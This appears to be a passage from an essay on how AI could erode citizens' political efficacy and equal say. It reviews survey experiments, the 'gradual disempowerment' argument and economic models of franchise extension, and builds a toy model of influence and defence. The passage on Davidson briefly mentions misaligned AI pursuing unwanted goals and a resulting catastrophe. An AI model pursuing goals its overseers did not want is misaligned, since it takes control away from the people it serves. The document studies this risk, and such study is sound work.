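Despite these problems, the experiment helps fill a gap left by the poll experiments, which changed beliefs only about single votes. The statement "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" is about voters as a whole, at least for participants who took "we" to mean the public. A short text about AI changed agreement with such statements by about 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect for a survey experiment.

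Some participants may have taken "we" to mean Britain instead. The winning side in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union used the slogan "take back control", so a statement about losing control may remind British people of Brussels or immigration. Random assignment spread such people evenly across the five versions, so the ambiguity can't explain the differences between them. But it makes the 45.4% with human officials a doubtful measure of how many people in Britain feel that voters have lost influence.

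Wuttke and colleagues did not measure whether people who felt this loss of control were less likely to vote. The only political preference they recorded was whether the state should use more or less AI. After reading about human officials, 45.4% wanted more. Only 23% did after reading about AI's benefits. Wuttke and colleagues suggest the AI in the text may have already met the demand, but perhaps some participants had become uneasy instead. After the risk versions, between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted less. These participants rejected the system, whereas people who come to accept what they can't change would be expected to make their peace with it, but rejecting it here only meant ticking "less AI", which was quick and carried no risk.

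Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success". A government introduces AI, people like the faster service, and the government uses more of it before people notice how much control they have lost. This prediction assumes that people learn about the risks as AI spreads, but they may not learn much from using it. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to take their tasks from a human manager or an algorithm. Weeks later, working for an "AI boss" had made little difference to people's views on AI in government decisions, whereas factual information about the technology had changed them significantly. People might therefore use an AI tax office for years without feeling any loss of control until a scandal or a newspaper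 investigation showed them how it worked.

### Expecting AI to take jobs

AI could also affect attitudes to democracy through people's expectations about work. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, used a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. On average, respondents thought AI replaces more jobs than it creates. Those who believed this more strongly were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, after controlling for social background and for political and technological attitudes. According to the University of Vienna, such engagement includes discussing technology, taking part in civic activities and helping to shape technology policy.

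The average answer was only slightly pessimistic. ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* gives it as 3.16 on a five-point scale, which is what the average would be if 16% of people chose the mildly pessimistic 4 and the rest chose the neutral 3. The article dates the survey to 2021, before the release of ChatGPT.

Later surveys have produced quite different results depending on the question. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* classed 37.5% of respondents as believing that AI substitutes for workers and has a range of harmful effects, and 33.5% as believing that it complements workers' skills. Most of the rest doubted that it would do much or were very uncertain. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) reports that many people fear losing their own job to AI, that a majority seem optimistic about its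 overall impact, and that answers vary with how the survey is framed.

Causation could also run the other way in the surveys, since someone who thinks that politicians serve big companies will probably expect those companies to use AI to cut staff. Granulo and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read that AI would replace human labour in the future, and others read that it would create new jobs. Those who read about replacement reported a greater erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with the future development of AI. A preprint of the same study had reported this pattern in a separate sample of 400 Americans.

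ScienceBlog calls the effect "very large" but gives no number, and a press summary is weak evidence of its size. The study also compared bad news with good news, so, as with the experiments on recalling power and powerlessness, either could have produced the difference. If the difference came mostly from stories about new jobs, headlines about job losses may do less damage to democracy than the study's title implies.

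Granulo and colleagues did not test the psychological mechanism that leads people to disengage, as the University of Vienna acknowledges. One possibility is that they feel powerless. A worker who expects a machine to replace her may think that neither her employer nor her government will need to listen to her any more. She might instead be angry that the government hasn't protected her, which would lower her trust without making her feel powerless, or she might be too worried about her rent to think about technology policy. These reactions would affect the defence of an equal say differently, because anger at injustice makes people more likely to protest.

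In LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), Granulo suggests telling people that the future of AI isn't fixed and that democratic choices can shape it. The advice is plausible, but the experiments compared two stories about jobs, so they didn't test whether such a message works better than no message. Its success would also depend on whether it was true. If a government told people that they could shape the future of AI and then ignored them, they might trust it less than if it had said nothing.

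### Petitions

Granulo and colleagues measured trust and willingness to engage, while Wuttke and colleagues measured only opinions. Neither team checked whether people voted, asked what they would accept in exchange for their vote, or gave them a chance to spend money or time defending it. Both had participants read short texts and recorded their answers soon afterwards. A third experiment comes a little closer to political action.

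For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. About 3,300, chosen at random, read nothing. The others read one of three statements about AI and automation by an invented politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted worse conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

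Without any statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% said they would sign a petition. The statements changed these figures as follows, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Would sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | no significant change |

The pessimistic result is hard to reconcile with the findings of Granulo and colleagues. Reading about job losses made people want more government action and did not make them significantly less willing to sign a petition. If anything, they were more willing than people who had read about new jobs, whereas Granulo and colleagues found that people who read about job losses were less willing to engage with the future development of AI. The two measures differ, since signing a petition is one specific act, while engaging with AI's future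 development is vague and sounds like a lot of work.

Battiston's politician warned in the pessimistic statement that jobs were at risk and then promised to protect workers. That promise may also matter, because it presents job losses as a problem that politics can solve. If the scenario in the other study offered no such remedy, its readers had less reason to think that political engagement would help. This would fit the research linking collective action to a belief that the group can succeed. An experiment could test this by giving all participants the same warning about jobs and telling only half of them what voters or unions have achieved in similar situations.

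The balanced statement made people more likely to want intervention but less likely to say they would ask for it. Battiston and colleagues found that the fall in willingness to sign came from people who had no clear opinion about AI beforehand. Serious arguments on both sides may make the subject seem important to undecided people but leave them unsure what to demand. In Finifter's terms, that is closer to meaninglessness than to powerlessness, because they can't tell what any choice would lead to.

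Many people were confused about AI even without reading such a statement. When those who had read none were given three explanations of how chatbots work, only 24% chose the correct one, that chatbots use prediction techniques. Random guessing would have produced 33%. People who know this little about AI may well feel unqualified to sign anything about it.

Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% signed one on the website, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would. The link appeared only at the end of the survey, when many people were probably keen to finish. Even so, signing takes perhaps a minute and carries hardly any risk. Any estimate of how many people would defend an equal say against a threat involving AI should start from figures like the 3% who signed rather than the 43% who said they would.

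Battiston and colleagues couldn't match the signatures on Change.org to the statements that people had read, so the percentages in the table cover only intentions. When they surveyed 2,991 participants again about two months later, they found that the statements no longer affected policy preferences. The effects in the other two studies may fade just as quickly. Outside an experiment, though, people hear about AI repeatedly. A woman whose benefits depend on an AI system may think about it every month, and each unexplained decision could renew her sense that nobody is in charge.

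Duty or dislike of the other party might still bring such a person to the polls, though it is hard to hate the prospect of the other party winning if one thinks neither party will be in charge.

The value people place on their vote might fall more easily than their turnout. The texts about AI dependency describe officials who are still formally in charge but can no longer check or correct the system. If citizens think like the participants in the shareholder experiment, who paid extra for a vote only when the group's decision mattered, reading such texts should lower the price they would ask to give up their right to vote.

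### Consulting the public about AI

Officials and researchers sometimes count very little as participation in AI. *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?* reviewed the literature and found that much of it used participation to justify city governments' adoption of AI. The argument was that AI makes services efficient, efficient services satisfy citizens, and satisfied citizens are in some sense participating. On this view, a resident who gets a parking permit in thirty seconds has taken part in governing her city, even though she has not influenced any of its decisions.

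That reasoning fails because trust and the feeling of lost control can rise together, as they did with Wuttke and colleagues' benefits version. A city that measured only satisfaction would record a success and miss that residents felt less in control.

Some projects let people make decisions about AI. In *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*, participants discussed and voted on questions about AI models through a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), an online body that runs on rules written in software. People who had more trust in the fairness of AI tended to feel more strongly that the distribution of voting power included their voice, with a correlation of about 0.3. This could mean that feeling included made people trust AI, that people who already trusted AI were more inclined to feel included, or that agreeable people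 gave high ratings to everything. The result doesn't show that voting made anyone feel more influential.

Teaching people about AI might raise their efficacy as much as consulting them would. *Beyond the machine*, a paper on public trust in AI, suggests that people with little confidence in their ability to deal with AI may become politically detached. This is a conjecture, but Shineman's experiment in Virginia gives some reason to take it seriously, since information about voting rights raised political efficacy there. But the participants learned that they had the right to vote or could apply to regain it. Someone who learns how an AI system works may also learn that she cannot influence it, and her internal efficacy could rise while her external efficacy falls.

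A consultation could have the same mixed effect. Suppose a city invites forty residents to spend four weekends studying an AI system for deciding welfare claims. They question the engineers, read about errors elsewhere and recommend that only a human official should be able to refuse a claim. On the last Sunday, most of them would probably say that they understood politics better and that the city was listening. Six months later, the city buys the system without the safeguard. The consultation would look like a success in a survey taken on the last Sunday, but a survey taken after the purchase might find that the residents felt as competent as before but much less heard, like the Czech adolescents who had protested. If Gamson was right about who mobilises, the consultation might have prepared these residents to oppose the city.

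## What the findings imply for gradual disempowerment

The residents whose advice the city ignored could still vote out the councillors responsible. Gradual disempowerment would weaken that remedy too, because governments and firms would no longer need much from the people they affect. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument in detail.

### Why governments and firms need people

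Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that governments and markets serve people's interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or boycotting companies. But governments and firms also look after people because they depend on them. A government that let its workers starve would lose tax revenue and soldiers, whether or not it held elections. In the blog post *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit says institutions serve human interests mostly because people are useful to them. The argument depends on this claim, which is hard to check because no society has ever done without human work.

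AI could remove the need for people without anyone intending it. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut a firm that doesn't, and a state that automates its army may gain an advantage over its rivals. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century. If that share collapsed, most people would have less to spend, and firms would have less reason to make what those people want.

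Governments would come to need citizens less in several ways:

- Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on people's wages, so a government would lose less by neglecting schools or provoking a strike.
- Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, and they come from the population they control. Automated surveillance and weapons would make their consent less important.
- AI systems could draft and interpret laws too complicated for citizens, or even politicians, to follow.

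All three reduce people's leverage, meaning what governments or firms would lose if people withdrew their work, taxes, votes or obedience. Suppose a government gets 90% of its revenue from taxes on people's work. If everyone stopped working for a month, it would lose about 7.5% of its annual revenue. If AI companies provided 90% of the revenue instead, the same strike would cost the government less than 1%.

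The nearest existing comparison is with rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or other resources and depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of a "token tax" on AI, also uses this comparison, but its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong for the last two. Many Saudis live comfortably but cannot vote for a national government, and their situation is a better warning for this argument than poverty would be. People whom the state looks after but doesn't listen to are close to Paige's "subordinate" category.

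Taxing AI and sharing out the money would not necessarily solve the problem. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people living on these payments would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Firms enriched by AI could also use their money to influence governments and public opinion, so people who lost economic power could lose political power too.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible outcome in which people still vote, but citizens and even politicians no longer have much influence over the most important decisions.

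### The vote as a concession

Rich elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to people who were likely to use it to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the elites did so mainly because they feared revolution.

Elites could have offered the poor money instead of the vote, but nobody had reason to believe they would keep paying once the danger had passed. Suppose that sharing the elite's wealth would be worth $1,000 a year to each poor family, but the poor are organised enough to threaten revolution in only one year out of ten. The elite will pay only in those years, so a family can expect an average of $100 a year. If the family could vote, it could help set taxes every year and expect the full $1,000. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, giving the poor the vote therefore lets the elite make a believable promise to keep sharing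 its wealth.

It follows that a constant threat of revolution makes an extension of the vote less likely. If the poor can threaten the elite in nine years out of ten, they can expect $900 a year without the vote, which may be enough to prevent a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state in the nineteenth century, before full democracy.

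The British record fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account reasonably well. Riots preceded the reform of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." During the calmer 1850s, Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote, but most of the House of Commons saw no need. Parliament did extend it in 1867, after a sharp economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park. Some historians give more weight to competition between the parties. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the Conservatives, who passed the 1867 reform, added far more voters in the towns than in the rural areas where they were strong, and lost the next election.

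The model assumes that the elite can't take the vote back, and this assumption matters most for a future with AI. France had universal male suffrage by 1849, but restrictions in 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million men. Acemoglu and Robinson later dropped the assumption in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, where democracy may not last because the elite has an incentive to mount a coup. If AI permanently ended the threat of revolution, only that assumption would protect the vote in the original model.

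People have also gained the vote for reasons other than fear of revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute British women's suffrage mostly to changing social values. Suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but they didn't pose a serious threat of revolution. Values might therefore preserve a right that nobody can fight for. The example is only partly reassuring, because Acemoglu and Robinson also think votes for women threatened the wealth of the rich much less than votes for the poor did.

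The vote may also have been a weaker promise of redistribution than the model implies. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues later concluded that democracy does not always reduce after-tax inequality, and that its effects on redistribution and the economy can push inequality in different directions.

### Objections to the argument

In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that people have much control to lose and asks when humans were ever in control. He notes that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, with or without AI, but that societies rarely exploit lone individuals because people don't collude enough. He expects AI systems to collude no better, which would leave plenty of checks and balances.

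In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI systems don't need to collude, since a thousand firms can each replace their own staff without consulting one another. The lone individual in Cowen's argument also benefits from belonging to a group that others need. A government could easily do without one baker, but the courts and police that protect him exist partly because the government can't do without millions of workers. Similarly, a person can doubt that one vote matters without doubting that votes matter collectively.

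In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson expects some people to stay in charge. He argues that owners of capital would still receive income from it, and that presidents and heads of AI companies would keep their powers unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals people didn't want. If the systems were aligned, he thinks power would more likely become extremely concentrated. He guesses that everyone being disempowered despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either that outcome or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

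Most people would lose their influence whether it passed to machines or to a few dozen company owners and officials. Which of these happens therefore matters little for an equal say, though it matters a great deal for predicting who would rule.

Davidson's capital owners might also be less secure than he thinks. One reply to his post points out that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while someone who lives entirely on a pension may starve if she loses it. Another reply compares his presidents to the British monarch, who has almost no say in spending the taxes that officials still collect in his name. A further commenter objects that kings didn't lose their powers quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The British case shows that a formal position can outlast its power, but also that the people losing power may notice and fight.

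Davidson also thinks people could deal with gradual disempowerment as it emerged, when they would understand it better. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related criticism from sociology, arguing that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would slow it, such as social conflict and organised opposition. People's responses would depend on how they understood AI as well as on what it did. Customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI was about to take away people's influence could cause a revolt before that happened.

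As Jedlička points out, the original account by Kulveit and colleagues says little about how people would react. But they do argue that automated surveillance and policing could make protest and revolution less effective. The dispute is partly about timing, since a response could succeed while governments still need workers and soldiers but might fail twenty years later.

Another objection is that institutions may serve people less well today than the argument assumes. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* notes that the argument assumes institutions are responsive enough for people to correct them, and that misjudging this would affect everything that follows. The collapse of external efficacy in the United States makes this a fair concern, though survey answers can't establish how responsive the government is. If people have little influence now, they have less to lose but are also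 less able to defend what they have.

### A model of influence and defence

A small model can show where felt powerlessness fits into the argument. It is an illustration, and nobody has estimated its numbers.

Let r be the real influence that people have together, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). For now, assume that they perceive it correctly. Let a be how much they do to defend it:

a = a0 + b·r

Here a0 is defence that doesn't depend on efficacy, such as protest out of moral conviction, and b measures how much more people do when they have more influence. Next year's influence is

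r − d + k·a

where d is the influence that AI takes away each year and k is the leverage of defence, or how much influence people save for each unit of effort.

Influence holds steady when k·a equals d. The level of r at which this happens is

(d − k·a0) / (k·b)

If r is below this threshold, people defend their influence too little to make up for the yearly loss. They have less influence the next year, so they defend it even less. Above the threshold, their influence grows until it reaches 1.

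Suppose d = 0.05, k = 0.1, b = 0.5 and a0 = 0.2. The threshold is then (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.05 = 0.6. A population whose influence starts at 0.5 loses only 0.005 in the first year, which hardly anyone would notice. Its influence falls to about 0.44 after ten years and 0.33 after twenty, and reaches zero after about 37. A population that starts at 0.7 gains influence instead, although both populations respond to their influence in the same way.

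The table shows what happens when a0 or k changes.

| Defence regardless of efficacy (a0) | Leverage (k) | Threshold | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | People keep their influence only if they start with at least 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | Any influence at all is enough to recover |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.6 | People lose their influence wherever they start |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | Even full influence only just holds |

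Raising a0 to 0.5 removes the danger because people then do enough to offset the yearly loss even when they feel almost powerless. A population that strongly feels it would be wrong to lose its say could therefore keep it through a period of low efficacy.

Halving k has the opposite effect. The threshold becomes 1.6, and since influence can't exceed 1, no starting point is safe. Even people with full influence would lose it all in about 40 years. To offset the yearly loss without relying on efficacy, they would need an a0 of 1, twice the previous value. Determination can make up for lost leverage only if people can keep becoming more determined.

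The model treats d and k as fixed, which favours the defenders. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, the spread of AI would make influence disappear faster and defence less effective. Effort would then achieve the most at the start, when people would have the least reason to think it necessary.

Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting what AI systems may own, both of which would reduce d. They also propose faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that bargain on people's behalf, which might raise k. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because countries and companies that ignored them could gain an advantage. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts their argument and says he knows of no good solution.

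### Withdrawal, habit or protest

If people lost influence as the model describes, they might give up, carry on voting as before, or protest.

In a spiral of withdrawal, people defend their influence less because they have less of it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar spiral within institutions. Officials come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they hand more decisions to AI. People then lose the ability to make those decisions, and eventually can't challenge the AI at all. The last step doesn't follow automatically. Citizens who have forgotten how to check a tax return can still vote for a party that promises to hire auditors, if the government still has the power to hire them.

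The strength of the spiral would depend on b, the link between influence and defence. The poll experiments provide little evidence about b, because they concerned single votes, while r is the influence of all voters together. The research on collective efficacy and protest is more relevant and gives some support for a spiral, though the link with actual behaviour was modest and may not be causal.

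People could still lose influence if the link were weak. If b were only 0.1 and the other numbers stayed at their original values, people would lose influence from any starting point, because they would do too little to defend it even when they had plenty. Falling efficacy would hardly speed up the decline, but stopping it would depend almost entirely on duty, anger or moral conviction.

If people kept voting out of duty or dislike of the other party, high turnout could hide a loss of influence. The American surveys showed that turnout is a poor measure of how influential people feel, and it may be no better a measure of their actual influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a case in which people keep formal authority after losing effective influence. It counts this as permanent disempowerment only if they have also permanently lost any realistic way to regain it.

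A better test than turnout would be whether election results still change what governments do. Suppose one party promises to let only human officials refuse welfare claims, and the other promises to leave refusals to AI. If both parties do the same thing in office, election after election, voters have lost influence over that decision, even if 90% of them vote. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how effectively democratic procedures influence outcomes, how complex laws become and how far AI systems take part in making policy.

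Lastly, people may protest once they see what they are losing. Jedlička lists reactance, the urge to resist a threat to one's freedom, among the mechanisms that could change the course of AI. The research on injustice and collective action also suggests this, as does the British experiment on AI in government. But as the petition study showed, far fewer people act than say they would.

The model can include this reaction by adding c units of defence for each unit of influence lost in the previous year. Let c be 5 and k be 0.1. If people lose 0.1 in a single year, they add 0.5 of defence, which wins back 0.05. If they lose the same amount in ten yearly steps of 0.01, each step wins back 0.005, which also comes to 0.05. A gradual loss is therefore no safer for the government than a sudden one if people respond in proportion to every loss.

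Spreading the loss over time becomes safer only if people fail to notice small losses. If nobody reacts to a loss of less than 0.02 in a year, the sudden loss still provokes the same response, but the ten small ones provoke none. This weakens the hope that people will respond to gradual disempowerment as it emerges. The half a million people who marched in Hong Kong in 2003 were opposing a particular bill, and a government that slowly stops needing its citizens may never give them a bill like that to oppose.

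Protest could still break out over something smaller, such as a wrongly refused benefit or a wave of redundancies. Citizens might vote normally for years, protest fiercely over a scandal, win some concessions and then lose more influence after the protests ended. The three responses can therefore occur in the same country.

### Feeling influential without being influential

The model seems to support persuading people that they have more influence than they do. If people overestimate r by 0.2, they defend it more, and the threshold in the original example falls from 0.6 to 0.4. A government or charity might therefore conclude that it should raise political efficacy by any means available.

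But people may then spend their effort where it does no good. Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) describes eight levels of participation, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Levels three to five (informing, consulting and placating people) are forms of tokenism. Officials who placate residents let them give advice but keep the right to decide. Residents can negotiate with those in power only from the sixth level, partnership, upward.

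Suppose that a series of consultations leads people to overestimate their influence by 0.2, but also diverts half of their effort into meetings that can't change any decision. Each unit of effort now saves half as much influence, which is the same as halving k. People put in more effort because they feel more influential, but the threshold still rises to 1.4 and they are certain to lose.

Token participation may also reduce the total effort, because people who feel fairly treated, like the workers in the shift rota example, have less reason to strike or go to court.

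Consultation and civic education could still help, because people who underestimate their influence might defend it better if they knew how much they had. For instance, a union could show its members which laws earlier strikes had changed. A council could hand residents control of part of its AI budget, which would put them near the top of Arnstein's ladder. Both would give people better grounds for feeling influential, whereas a campaign telling them that their voice matters would not.

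### What an equal but tiny say protects

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished between equal political impact and equal political influence. A person's impact is the difference she can make with her own vote, while her influence includes the difference she can make by persuading others. A television presenter and a night porter have the same impact in an election, but the presenter probably has far more influence. In *Dworkin and Political Equality*, Josse places this distinction within Dworkin's principle that all citizens must be treated with equal concern. That principle can be read as a demand about political procedures or about the outcomes they produce.

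Equality of impact and equality of influence both compare citizens with one another, and neither guarantees that citizens can achieve much together. If AI systems made every important decision, the presenter and the porter would still have equal impact, because neither would have any. Their influence would also be more equal than it is now. A country could therefore become more equal in Dworkin's terms while its people lost control of it.

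An equal say can protect a person's status even when it doesn't affect any decision. Someone whom the law counts as an equal voter has some assurance that nobody ranks her below the others. The students who turned down money for a voting right they didn't use may have valued it partly for this reason. If so, people might defend their vote even when they felt powerless, which would raise a0. But the shareholder experiment suggests that this motive may fade if people come to see elections as a ceremony.

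An equal vote can also be a barrier to domination. A ruler who wants to ignore some citizens permanently must either keep winning elections in which they can vote or openly take away their right to vote, which gives them a visible loss to protest against. Gradual disempowerment gets around this barrier because citizens keep the right to vote while the government's need for them disappears.

The vote is probably most useful as a basis for collective action. Each voter's impact is tiny, but elections let people with little money combine their votes, and campaigns give them a regular occasion to persuade one another. Dworkin's idea of influence matters most here. The porter can help to organise thousands of other porters, and a party may change its policy to win them over.

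Organising still has to threaten something the other side needs. Suppose the bank makes every decision in the cooperative building. The owners can still agree at their annual meeting to stop paying the mortgage until the bank listens. If the bank earns so much elsewhere that it can do without their payments, they will still have one vote each but nothing to bargain with.
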